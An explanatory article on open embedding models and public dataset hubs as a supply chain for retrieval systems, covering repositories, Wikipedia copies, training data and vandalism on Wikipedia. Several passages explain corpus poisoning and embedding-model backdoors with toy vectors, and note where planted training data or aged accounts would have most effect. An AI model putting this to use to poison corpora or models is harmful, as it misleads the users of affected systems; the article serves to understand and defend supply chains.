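# Open embedding models and public dataset hubs as a supply chain: whose text retrieval systems download, and who can change it

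## What does a retrieval system download, and from where?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The documents supply information that the model's training left out, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news, without retraining the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters (the numbers fixed in training) do not contain.

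The search usually depends on an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The collection of passages is the corpus, and the part of the system that finds the closest passages is the retriever. A team can train its own embedding model and assemble its own corpus, or download both from a hub, a public site where anyone can publish models and datasets. Hugging Face's hub holds over 3 million models and 1 million datasets, according to the company's *Hub documentation*. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was the most downloaded model in a snapshot of 9 July 2026. It had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 most downloaded models. Each download is a file retrieval,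 and one busy server can make many, so the count does not measure the number of users or working systems.

Before a user sees an answer, people have written the text, copied it, trained the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and uploaded the files. These are often different people who have never dealt with one another. Software engineers call such a series of suppliers a supply chain. A change made early in the chain can reach everyone further down.

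### Similarity as arithmetic

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how an embedding model turns a text into a vector. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers then compute a vector for each token that depends on the neighbouring tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". Pooling then combines the token vectors into one, often by averaging them. Each model produces vectors of a fixed length regardless of how long the text is, such as 384 numbers for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 768 for many larger models.

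To compare a query *q* with a passage *p*, most systems use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the system first scales every vector to length 1 (a unit vector), the bottom equals 1 and only the sum remains. Take a toy model whose vectors have just two numbers, a query at (0.8, 0.6) and three stored passages:

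- A at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- B at (1, 0) scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80
- C at (0, 1) scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

A system that returns only the best match returns passage A. The calculation does not measure whether A is true. A false passage on the right subject can score higher than a correct one if it is worded more like the user's question.

### From a document to an answer

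A retrieval system does most of its preparation before anyone asks a question. It first splits documents into smaller pieces, called chunks, because an embedding model accepts only a limited amount of text at once. The Hugging Face user priyaganesh2050 notes in *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* that this model cuts off any input after 256 word pieces, so a long article fed in whole would lose most of its text.

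Whoever splits a corpus has to judge how finely to do it, and that choice can affect what a system finds even if the words stay the same. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared passages of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens, with a separate index for each size. It also logged whether the correct answer survived the splitting, since some answers are lost before any search. In Baidya's tests, retrieval quality levelled off at about 32 tokens a passage and collapsed for every model below about 16.

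The system then embeds each passage and stores the vectors and passages in an index. Comparing a query with every stored vector is feasible for tens of thousands of passages but, Baidya writes, not for millions. Large systems use approximate search instead. One common technique sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the query. This is far faster but occasionally misses a passage that an exact comparison would have found.

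When a question arrives, the system runs it through the same embedding model it used for the passages (Kim et al., 2026, *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*) and takes the few closest passages. Some systems then use a second, slower model to improve the order of this short list. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) joined the five best passages in document order and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-5, with one line above them asking for an answer based on this context and the user's question below. The language model receives everything as one stretch of text, and the template has no place for who wrote a passage, when, or how the copy was obtained.

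Real systems depart from this outline. Keyword search matches exact words and needs no embedding model. Tang and colleagues call it a strong baseline that takes little compute, and they consider combining it with vector search a robust default. A tampered embedding model could not affect a system that used keywords alone, but a tampered corpus could still distort its results. In "agentic" systems, the language model chooses whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, though the corpus and the embedding model may still be the same downloaded files.

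### What a hub repository holds

Hugging Face keeps each model or dataset in a repository, a folder with a history. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* explains that whoever creates a repository chooses its name and its owner, which is either a personal account or an organisation. Each saved set of changes is a commit, and visitors can see what each commit changed. A contributor can propose a change as a pull request instead of editing the main version directly. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a function that downloads a whole repository at a chosen revision. The downloader can specify that revision by the commit's full identifier.

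For example, the repository of sentence-transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, almost three years after its first upload, contained about 91 megabytes of weights, tokenizer files with the vocabulary and the rules for breaking text into tokens, and small configuration files that set out the network's structure and the pooling step. It also contained a training script and a README file that served as the model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends that a card describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, and its training. The hub prompts publishers for a card, but they can skip it.

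The history of that repository listed 16 commits and 10 contributors. Several commits added the weights again in another file format, because different software loads different formats, and some of these files arrived more than two years after the original upload. Two systems that both used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 may therefore have loaded different files. The history can show that a 91-megabyte weights file changed, but a reader cannot tell from it what the new numbers do, whereas a list of changes to a text file shows the altered words.

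A model's name is also a weak guide to which account a program depends on. The account priyaganesh2050 hosts a copy of this model under the same name. The copy credits the original authors, refers anyone who wants the canonical version to the original repository, and omits several of the file formats. It shows no sign of anything improper, but a program that loads it depends on a different account from one that loads the original.

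Dataset repositories hold text rather than model weights, and some hold vectors that the publisher has already computed. The main reason to use these vectors is to avoid the cost of computing them. In *Wikivecs*, Duderstadt (2025) embedded every article in a multilingual snapshot of Wikipedia, which took several days on H100s (Nvidia's data-centre processors) and produced nearly a terabyte of data. RAPIDS's *Wiki-all Dataset* offers 88 million vectors of 768 numbers each, about 251 gigabytes in total, made from 128-token pieces of Wikipedia.

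Precomputed vectors work only with the model that made them, because each model represents text differently. Supabase's *wikipedia-en-embeddings* therefore has a separate file for each of three models. The vectors also need the matching text. The Wikivecs vector files contain no articles, and each vector belongs to the article in the same row of the 1 November 2023 snapshot, a Wikimedia dataset that Duderstadt obtained through Hugging Face. If somebody swapped two rows of that text, a search would find the right vector and return the wrong article.

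### Two routes of influence

One of the two ways text can affect an answer is through the embedding model's training data, which the user never sees. That data shapes the model's weights, which determine where each vector lies and therefore which passages the retriever finds. In a non-malicious example from Baidya, a model that learned to place paraphrases close together may do badly at matching questions with answers, because a question and its correct answer are usually worded very differently.

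Text in the corpus affects the output more directly, because the retriever can insert it word for word into the language model's prompt. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) counts it as an advantage that an operator can update the information a system uses by editing the corpus, without retraining. An intruder who can edit the corpus can also change that information without retraining.

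In the toy example, changing either the corpus or the model alone can change which passage the system returns. If somebody adds a passage D at (0.8, 0.6), it scores 1.00 and displaces A, though the model is unchanged. If instead D is absent and altered weights place the same query at (0.28, 0.96), with the stored passages where they were, C scores 0.96, A about 0.94 and B 0.28, so the system returns C. The corpus is unchanged in this second case, so checking every passage in it would find nothing wrong.

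In corpus poisoning, an attacker places text in a corpus so that the retriever returns it and the system's answers change. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *DisarmRAG* that this text must be retrieved for the targeted query and then lead the language model to the attacker's answer. Researchers report the result as an attack success rate, the share of targeted queries for which the system gives that answer. Attackers can also poison training data, in which case the harm ends up in the weights of the model trained on it.

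A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model's weights that appears only for inputs the attacker chose. In the toy case, a backdoor would move one query to (0.28, 0.96) and leave all the others where they were, so a test on ordinary queries would give normal scores.

People often confuse two further terms that concern the defence, integrity and provenance. Integrity means that a file is unchanged since a given party approved it. It is usually checked with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, or a digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly these bytes. Provenance is the record of where a text or model came from, who produced it and what they did to it. Duderstadt claims "fully open provenance" for Wikivecs because the makers of its embedding model published their training data, code and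 weights. Most publishers disclose much less. Even so, this openness doesn't establish that any given Wikipedia article was correct on 1 November 2023. Integrity doesn't establish it either, since an exact copy of a vandalised article would pass an integrity check.

### The chain from source to answer

Text that reaches an answer typically passes through six stages: source, snapshot, hub copy, download, index and answer. Ente's *Ensu Knowledge Packs* documents all six for one small product, an assistant that runs entirely on the user's phone and searches ready-made extracts from Wikipedia.

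| Stage | In Ente's English Wikipedia pack | Who can change what comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Wikipedia articles | Wikipedia's editors |
| Snapshot | The dump of 7 July 2026 | Whoever produces the dump |
| Hub copy | Opening passages of 526,155 articles, with their vectors | Ente, which selects the articles, and anyone else with write access to its repository |
| Download | A pack of about 358 megabytes, and an embedding model from another repository, ggml-org's | The owners of both repositories |
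| Index | Vectors of 512 numbers, which the phone compares with the query | Ente, which computed them |
| Answer | Retrieved passages in the prompt, with links to their sources | Ente, as maker of the app |

Text can be embedded before or after it is downloaded. A team that downloads plain text builds its own index afterwards. Ente embeds the text before publishing it, so its users receive the index along with the text and rely on Ente for both. Ente also supplies a manifest, a file that lists the date of the dump, the embedding model and the settings. The user's phone loads the same model file that Ente used to embed the passages, so that queries and passages go through a "bit-identical model".

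The links in the answers may not show the text the language model used. To save space, the pack doesn't store a web address for each passage. The app rebuilds the address from the article's title, so the link opens the current version of the article. Suppose the pack contains text from July and an editor removed a false sentence from the article in August. A user who follows the link in October won't find that sentence, but the assistant can keep repeating it until Ente builds a new pack and the phone downloads it.

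## Whose text is in the corpora and in the embedding models' training data?

Ente built its pack from a dump, one of Wikimedia's bulk exports of Wikipedia's text. A developer who doesn't want to process a dump can download a copy that someone else has cleaned. Hubs offer many such copies, which differ in date, in which articles they include and in how much of each article they keep.

### Wikipedia, frozen at different dates

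The obvious choice is wikimedia/wikipedia, hosted under the account of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It covers more than 300 languages, and its English part has about 6.4 million articles. A May 2026 list of datasets on Hugging Face showed it with 61.6 million rows, 241,000 downloads and a last update on 9 January 2024, but the articles come from a snapshot of 1 November 2023.

Wikimedia's account owns the *wikipedia* repository. Volunteers wrote the text and Wikimedia exported it, but a Hugging Face employee uploaded at least some of it. One branch of the repository lists four contributors, and its newest commit, which added the Norwegian articles, came from an account marked as Hugging Face staff.

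Each row has only four fields: a number, a web address, a title and the text. The cleaning removes references and, according to Hugging Face's *FineWiki*, all tables and mathematics. For example, the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article on the Greek election of March 1933 gives the winning party's 118 seats, but the party's 434,550 votes are in a table. An assistant that searches a copy without tables can answer a question about the seats but may find nothing about the votes, unless the prose repeats them.

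The dataset's card follows a standard template that includes the heading "Who are the source language producers?" In a copy of the card on Hugging Face, that heading and the ones for personal information, bias and curators have only a placeholder asking for more information. Readers can easily guess the answer here because they know roughly who writes Wikipedia, but a program that reads cards to record where text came from would not find it.

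Wikimedia has a newer dataset under a separate name, structured-wikipedia. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's data-access business, describes it in *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face* as a snapshot taken in May 2026, with 7.6 million English and 2.87 million French articles in about 48 gigabytes. It keeps the tables, references and infoboxes (the summary panels beside many articles), and records the exact revision each article came from. It covers only those two languages, so a developer who wants Wikimedia's own copy of the Polish or Arabic Wikipedia from Hugging Face still gets text from 2023.

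Kaggle, another hub, has had its own version since April 2025. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Kaggle Dataset using Structured Contents Snapshot* (2025), the first upload left out references, which were available only through the company's bulk download interface. Wikimedia Enterprise updated this version in May 2026 too.

Wikimedia Enterprise says the English Wikipedia is edited once every six seconds. At that rate, editors have made about 15 million changes since November 2023. The company considers an old snapshot usually good enough for training a model but recommends current text for answering users' questions. It also sells current text, so the advice suits its business. But while many of the edits missing from the old copy will be trivial, others will have corrected errors that it still contains.

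FineWiki is Hugging Face's attempt at a better copy of Wikipedia. Hugging Face took snapshots from August 2025 in 325 languages and worked from the web pages as readers see them, because Wikipedia's source text is full of templates that are hard to reconstruct. FineWiki has 61.6 million pages, of which 6,614,655 are English. It keeps tables and mathematics, and each row includes a revision number and the date of the last edit. It drops references, notes and external links, so passages lack the sources their authors cited. Hugging Face also filtered out some pages that Wikipedia's editors had left in place, namely very short pages with no infobox and, in other languages, pages written mostly in English.

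The million or so extra English rows in Wikimedia's newer dataset are not all new articles. FineWiki removes disambiguation pages, which list the possible meanings of a title. A re-upload of structured-wikipedia on Hugging Face includes them, such as a page whose entire summary is "12E may refer to:". A retriever could return that unhelpful line to somebody asking about 12E.

### Copies of copies

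Users re-upload datasets as they do models. The re-upload on Hugging Face that copies Wikimedia's dataset card had 8 downloads in its last recorded month. Its sample code still loads wikimedia/wikipedia, so a user who runs it gets the original instead of the copy.

A second re-upload on Hugging Face has the same four columns but different text. Both copies have the article on anarchism as number 12, with the same web address. One copy's article opens by calling anarchism sceptical of "all justifications for authority", while the other's says it is sceptical of authority and rejects involuntary hierarchy. The copiers probably used snapshots from different dates. But neither row has a date or a revision number, so a user with only one copy can't tell which version it is, or whether somebody has altered it since it was copied from Wikipedia.

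Some re-uploaders add something useful. Stanford OVAL, a university laboratory that works on virtual assistants, offers *wikipedia* (2024), a version prepared for retrieval in ten languages. It has a folder dated 1 November 2024, which makes it a year newer than Wikimedia's multilingual copy.

The newest copy with a clear date is *Meddies Multilingual Wikipedia* on Hugging Face, which a third party exported from Wikipedia's search index as it stood on 28 June 2026. It keeps a timestamp and version for each article, covers 17 languages and had 22 downloads in its last recorded month. It has only 3,255,704 English articles, about half as many as FineWiki. The gap is smaller in German, where it has 76% as many pages as FineWiki, and in Vietnamese, where it has 88%. The dataset card describes no filter that would explain these differences. A team that chose this copy because it is recent could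 miss about half of English Wikipedia without noticing, since a retriever returns the closest passages it has and doesn't indicate when a better one is missing.

The 2023 text keeps spreading because other products use or link to it. Duderstadt's Wikivecs vectors match only the rows of that snapshot. Oumi, a framework for training models, includes a Wikipedia loader whose documentation refers users to wikimedia/wikipedia. Updating a vector store is harder than updating the text it was built from, because someone also has to recompute the vectors for every changed article.

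### Search questions and the passages that answer them

Researchers also publish corpora with questions to measure how well a retriever finds the right passage. Microsoft's MS MARCO pairs questions that people typed into Bing with passages from web pages, and Google's Natural Questions pairs questions from Google searches with Wikipedia articles. Paid crowd workers wrote the questions in HotpotQA, most of which require facts from two Wikipedia articles to answer. The BEIR benchmark puts these collections and others into one format.

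Each collection has at least two groups of authors, the people who asked the questions and the people whose text answers them, and few in either group knew that they were writing for a retrieval system.

The same collections serve as training data. A Hugging Face page lists several MS MARCO training sets that the maintainers of sentence-transformers host under their own account, one with 80.6 million rows. It also lists NanoBEIR, a smaller version of BEIR from the company Zeta Alpha, to which the maintainers added keyword-search scores. A developer who trains on "MS MARCO" may therefore be using rows that someone has selected or processed since Microsoft released them.

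This double use affects how much a buyer can learn from a benchmark score. IBM reports BEIR results for its embedding models in *Granite Embedding Models* (2025), but it also trains them on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER (a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia), which are all part of BEIR. Even if no test question leaked into the training data, the models were trained on the same kind of question and the same encyclopedia, and a company's internal documents may look very different from Wikipedia.

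### What all-MiniLM-L6-v2 learned from

Sentence-transformers, which publishes the most downloaded embedding model, describes the model's training data in unusual detail. The model card lists the data in 32 rows, each with a count. Almost all the rows contain pairs of texts that belong together, such as a comment and a reply, or a title and the text below it. The table below combines rows from the same source and gives percentages of the card's total.

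| Source | Pairs (millions) | Share of the pool | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments, 2015–2018 | 726.5 | 62.1% | Reddit users |
| S2ORC (titles, abstracts and citations of research papers) | 210.7 | 18.0% | Academics |
| WikiAnswers, duplicate questions | 77.4 | 6.6% | Users of a question site |
| Stack Exchange | 68.9 | 5.9% | Users of its question sites |
| PAQ | 64.4 | 5.5% | A model that wrote questions about Wikipedia passages |
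| MS MARCO | 9.1 | 0.8% | Bing users and web publishers |
| 17 smaller sets | 10.6 | 0.9% | Mixed, including Yahoo Answers, Quora and wikiHow users |

The rows add up to 1,167.6 million, about 2.4 million (0.2%) short of the total of 1,170,060,424 printed on the card. The gap may be a mistake in the table, but even this careful list doesn't fully account for the printed total.

The model's machine-readable dataset tags are a shorter list and leave out far more. Endor Labs, a security vendor, shows all 21 on its page *sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2*. They include Stack Exchange, WikiAnswers and MS MARCO, but not the big Reddit set. The closest tag is eli5, for a set of 325,475 pairs from a single Reddit forum. An inventory compiled from the tags alone would miss 62% of the pool.

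The training method determines what the model takes from all this text. The trainers gave the model a batch of pairs and, for each first text, had it pick out the true partner from all the second texts in the batch. Researchers call this contrastive training. For a batch of *n* pairs (*a*₁, *b*₁) to (*aₙ*, *bₙ*), the model adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log [ exp(*s*(*aᵢ*, *bᵢ*)) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*aᵢ*, *bⱼ*)) ]

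where *s* is the cosine similarity of two vectors multiplied by a constant. Suppose the constant is 10 and a comment's true reply scores a cosine of 0.8, against 0.4 and 0.2 for two unrelated replies. The fraction is then 0.98 and the comment adds only 0.02 to the sum. If the true reply scores 0.4 and an unrelated one 0.8, the fraction falls to 0.02 and the comment adds about 4, so training pushes the true pair closer together and the false one apart.

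The model learned from Reddit users' posts which replies tend to follow which comments, regardless of whether the replies were true. The habits of one website's users therefore influenced which texts the model treats as similar.

The comments may have contributed more or less to training than the 62% suggests. The trainers ran 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, or 102.4 million pairs in total, so they used less than 9% of the pool. They also sampled the datasets by chosen weights instead of in proportion to size. The configuration file with these weights is in the sentence-transformers repository, alongside the training script. With some work, a reader could use it to calculate how often each dataset was likely to be sampled, but the weights are probabilities, so they don't identify which comments the trainers drew.

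IBM's *Granite Embedding Models* gives a formula for this kind of sampling. The chance of drawing a batch from dataset *Dᵢ* is

*pᵢ* = |*Dᵢ*|^α / Σⱼ |*Dⱼ*|^α

where |*Dᵢ*| is the dataset's size. With α = 1, the shares match the sizes, and a smaller α favours the small datasets. IBM got its best results with 0.5 for English models and 0.9 for multilingual ones. To see the effect, apply 0.5 to two of the older model's datasets, although its trainers used weights of their own. The Reddit set is about 79 times the size of MS MARCO, but a trainer would draw from it only about 9 times as often. Each MS MARCO example would then come up about 9 times as often as each Reddit pair. For somebody hoping to influence a model through its training data, a few entries in a small and heavily sampled dataset could be worth more than many comments on a large site.

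The table also leaves out the text used in earlier training. The trainers started from an existing model, nreimers/MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased, which had already been trained on text. For that earlier training, the card only refers readers to the other model's card. The finished weights were therefore trained on more than the billion pairs, and a second account controls part of the record of that training.

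### What IBM discloses about its newer models

IBM built the Granite models for companies that care about licences and data sources. *Granite Embedding Models* lists many of the same sources that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 drew on: Stack Exchange, WikiAnswers, PAQ and research papers. Wikipedia plays a much larger part than in the older model, supplying pairs of titles and article text as well as passages for questions. The list doesn't include Reddit comments, the older model's largest source, or MS MARCO, which IBM left out because it is meant for research and not for commercial use. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained on 9.1 million MS MARCO examples, according to its model card, and its licence permits commercial use.

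Language models wrote some of the newer text. For the multilingual models, IBM used Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-3.5-MoE to write search queries for Wikipedia paragraphs in each of 12 languages. These two language models also rewrote paragraphs so that they stayed on the subject but no longer answered the query. The embedding model learns to rank these altered paragraphs, called hard negatives, below the real answer. If somebody copied them into a corpus by mistake, they would look like ordinary encyclopedia text.

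PAQ's machine-written questions already made up 5.5% of the pool for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and synthetic data have since become more varied. *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) describes some 8 million tables for which a language model wrote summaries, programming problems that another model translated and shortened, and about 2,000 invented conversations between a user and an assistant. The R2 models also reuse the first generation's English training data and add code. Before that, their underlying network was trained on 2 trillion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and code, which is too much text for identifying the individual writers to be practical.

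IBM also trains its models by distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the similarity scores of a larger one, the teacher. For the English Granite models, IBM made the teacher by further training Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model from the French company Mistral, on about 4 million pairs. Mistral's original training text therefore influenced the scores the student copies, although the student is not trained directly on that text. A complete list of the student's training pairs would not show this influence.

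IBM advertises the R2 models' "transparent data provenance". It names its public datasets, explains how it generated the synthetic text and reviews every dataset for licensing and personal information. Outsiders can look up a Stack Exchange thread but not the IBM-internal documents, which the reports describe as covering specific technical domains. The publisher of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 provides exact counts, sampling weights and a script. The makers of the model behind Wikivecs went further than either and released the training data itself. Outsiders can search the text for something planted in it only when the data is released this way, and even then they need to know roughly what to look for.

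### Where the downloads go

The older model's training data still matters because most users have not moved on to newer models, as far as download counts can show. Cloudsmith's *Top 10 most popular LLM models on Hugging Face* (2026) lists 142 million downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for January. The count on Hugging Face was 260 million in late May and about 254 million in late July.

The next table compares it with other widely used embedding models. The counts cover the preceding 30 days. Some come from two Hugging Face pages, a user's collection called *Embedding* and *Models that are currently deployed by the hf-inference provider*. The figure for bge-small-en-v1.5 comes from *Feature Extraction Models*, a catalogue by the vendor Mixpeek. Because the dates differ, small differences in rank mean little.

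| Model | Account | Downloads in 30 days | Source and date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | sentence-transformers | 254 million | Hugging Face, 25 July |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | BAAI | 49.1 million | Mixpeek, 27 May |
| paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2 | sentence-transformers | 48 million | Hugging Face, 26 May |
| bge-m3 | BAAI | 35.2 million | Hugging Face, 18 July |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | sentence-transformers | 27.6 million | Hugging Face, 16 April |
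| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | nomic-ai | 14.8 million | Hugging Face, 18 July |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Qwen | 10.8 million | Hugging Face, 25 July |
| NV-Embed-v2 | nvidia | 18,900 | Hugging Face, 25 July |

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has more than 23 times the downloads of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a much newer model from Alibaba. Two accounts, sentence-transformers and BAAI, publish the five most downloaded models. Few people run NV-Embed-v2, partly because it has 8 billion parameters, compared with 22.7 million for all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

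Concentration on this scale is normal for the hub as a whole. Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring review that the 200 most downloaded models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. In Friedman's July sample of 3,000 models, the top ten accounted for 24.8%. Models for similarity, feature extraction and ranking, the kinds that retrieval systems use, accounted for about 28.4%, compared with 17.6% for models that generate text, although public discussion of open models is mostly about the latter.

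Old models also stay in use because developers build them into software and leave them there. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* reports about 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in seven months and no model from 2026 among the 25 most downloaded. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) attributes both findings to Hugging Face's mid-year analysis. For comparison, theCUBE Research gives the entire Qwen family about 2 billion downloads over the same period, though Alibaba claims over 3 billion in six months, according to Fortune (2026).

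Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, and Friedman adds that they even include requests that only ask for information about a file. Hugging Face warns that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is small, so its real lead over its rivals could be much narrower than 23 to 1. The counts can also understate use, because a company that downloads the model once and serves a million customers from its own copy is counted once.

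The download count for one repository also excludes copies of the model. In Mixpeek's catalogue, a version of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converted for web browsers, under the account Xenova, had 4.1 million downloads. Such intermediaries account for a growing share of downloads across the hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analysed download logs for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. According to Hugging Face's summary, independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers adapt and republish models that others trained.

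The final table shows where the main sources are reused. If a publisher gives no date for the text, the table lists the latest possible date, based on when the dataset or model was released.

| Source | Author community | Date frozen | Where it is reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Volunteer editors | November 2023 in wikimedia/wikipedia, August 2025 in FineWiki, May 2026 in structured-wikipedia | Retrieval corpora, the Wikivecs vectors, Granite's training |
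| Reddit comments | Reddit users | 2015–2018 | Training of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
| Stack Exchange | People who ask and answer questions there | By 2022 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by 2025 for Granite | Training of both, with machine translations in the multilingual Granite models |
| WikiAnswers | Users of a question site | By 2014 | Training of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Granite |
| Research papers | Academics | By 2022 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by 2025 for Granite | Training of both |
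| MS MARCO | Bing users and web publishers | By 2018 | Training of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, BEIR |
| Natural Questions | Google users and Wikipedia editors | By 2019 | Training of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Granite, BEIR |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers and Wikipedia editors | By 2018 | Granite's training, BEIR |
| PAQ | A question-writing model, working from Wikipedia | By 2021 | Training of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Granite |
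| Synthetic queries and hard negatives | Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-3.5-MoE, working from Wikipedia | By 2025 | Training of the multilingual Granite models |

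## Who can edit the sources, and how long does bad text last?

Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and Reddit all depend on unpaid writers, but they have different rules about who may change or remove what someone else wrote.

| Site | Who may write | Who may change another person's text | Who removes text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Anyone, with or without an account, unless the page has protection | Anyone who may edit the page | Any editor can take text out of the current version, and administrators can delete whole pages |
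| Stack Exchange | Almost anyone, though some questions shut out new users | Users with enough reputation points; others can propose an edit for review | The author, moderators, and experienced users by vote |
| Reddit | Anyone with an account, within each forum's rules | In normal use, nobody | The author, the forum's volunteer moderators and Reddit's staff |

A Wikipedia reader who spots a false statement can correct it immediately. On Stack Exchange, a reader can vote a wrong answer down or post a better one, but the wrong answer often stays on the page with its low score. On Reddit, readers usually correct a false comment by replying to it. A training set made of pairs, like the one used to train all-MiniLM-L6-v2, may pair the false comment with a joke about it, and put the correction from further down the thread in another pair or leave it out.

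A site's owners can also break its rules. In 2016 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, admitted that he had secretly altered users' comments about him.

On all three sites, removing text changes only the site's own version. If a Reddit user deletes a 2016 comment today, a dataset compiled in 2018 still has it until the dataset's owner removes the row. Removing the row doesn't change models already trained on the dataset.

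### How Wikipedia catches bad edits

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles. People who edit without logging in now appear under a temporary account name, according to Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts. Their IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, used to be public, but now only some editors can see them, so an outsider checking a dataset's text can no longer look up whether two such edits came from the same connection.

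Wikipedia's protection policy lets administrators restrict who can edit individual pages. Semi-protection blocks edits from people who have no account or an unconfirmed one. Extended confirmed protection requires an account at least 30 days old with more than 500 edits. Under full protection, only administrators can edit. Someone could get past the first two levels by making harmless edits until their account qualifies.

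A milder measure, pending changes, lets new users edit but hides their edits from the general public until a reviewer accepts them, according to Wikipedia's page on pending changes. Logged-in users see the edits immediately. Reviewers seem to keep up, since Wikipedia's page on reviewing pending changes listed no pages waiting on 19 February 2026. But a program that copies the newest revision instead of the newest accepted one could pick up text that most readers never saw.

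New articles go through a separate check. According to Wikipedia's page on new pages patrol, outside search engines don't index an article until trusted editors have looked at it. This keeps unchecked articles out of search results, but it doesn't stop a program from copying them directly from Wikipedia.

Edits to ordinary articles mostly go live at once and are checked afterwards. *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a research task on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public work tracker, describes four speeds at which bad edits are caught. Filters block some edits before publication. Bots revert (undo) others, often within seconds. Editors who watch recent changes, or articles they care about, catch more within minutes. The remaining bad edits stay until somebody happens to notice them, which can take years.

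The share of bad edits that bots revert varies widely by language. A list on Wikimedia Phabricator has nine Wikipedias whose communities built such bots, including ClueBot NG on the English one. According to another Phabricator task, bots reverted 75% of the edits that a model had rated low-quality on Romanian Wikipedia, 37% on Spanish and none on Italian, which had no such bot. About 20% of such edits on English Wikipedia were not reverted at all, though one participant asked whether the model had misjudged some of them. Bots also misjudge edits. On average, people reversed about 10% of the bots' reverts, although some of those people may have been vandals restoring their own work.

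Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied four periods in early 2011 when ClueBot NG was out of action. Damaging edits took almost twice as long to disappear during those periods, but people did eventually revert them, so the bot mainly sped up the removal of damage.

Editors usually remove obvious vandalism from Wikipedia quickly. In *Study of vandalism survival times*, Cobb (2009) found that vandalism lasted a median of four minutes, but some subtle vandalism lasted months or years. A more recent analysis for the 2024 elections, reported on Wikimedia Phabricator, covers 142,538 edits, of which editors reverted 9.49%. The median revert took about 92 minutes, and the slowest quarter took more than 19 hours. Cobb looked only at vandalism, while the election figures cover any reverted edit, so the longer median doesn't show that Wikipedia has become slower.

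Newcomers' edits show a similar spread. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) counted 16,381 newcomer edits that Wikipedia had tagged as reverted. About 77% of the reverts came within 48 hours, including 1,375 by newcomers undoing their own edits. Neither count includes bad edits that nobody has reverted yet, so both overstate how quickly Wikipedia removes errors.

In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) examined which edits stayed on US politicians' pages during the 2024 election, annotating more than 1,700 edits by hand. Editors quickly reverted the edits that a model rated as high-risk, but problematic text with a lower risk score could persist. Overt misinformation was rare, at about 1%.

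### Hoaxes that survive the first day

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 articles on English Wikipedia that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. They measured the time from when a patroller first checked each hoax to when somebody flagged it. Editors flagged 90% within an hour, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

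A hoax's prospects improved the longer it had already lasted. If *S*(*t*) is the share of hoaxes that survive longer than *t* days, the chance that a hoax of age *t* survives another *d* days is

*S*(*t* + *d*) / *S*(*t*)

About 8% of the hoaxes survived the first day and 4% survived the first month. The early checks had removed the clumsy hoaxes and left the convincing ones, so a hoax that got through its first day had roughly a 50% chance of lasting another month. Kumar and colleagues put its chance of lasting another year at 18%.

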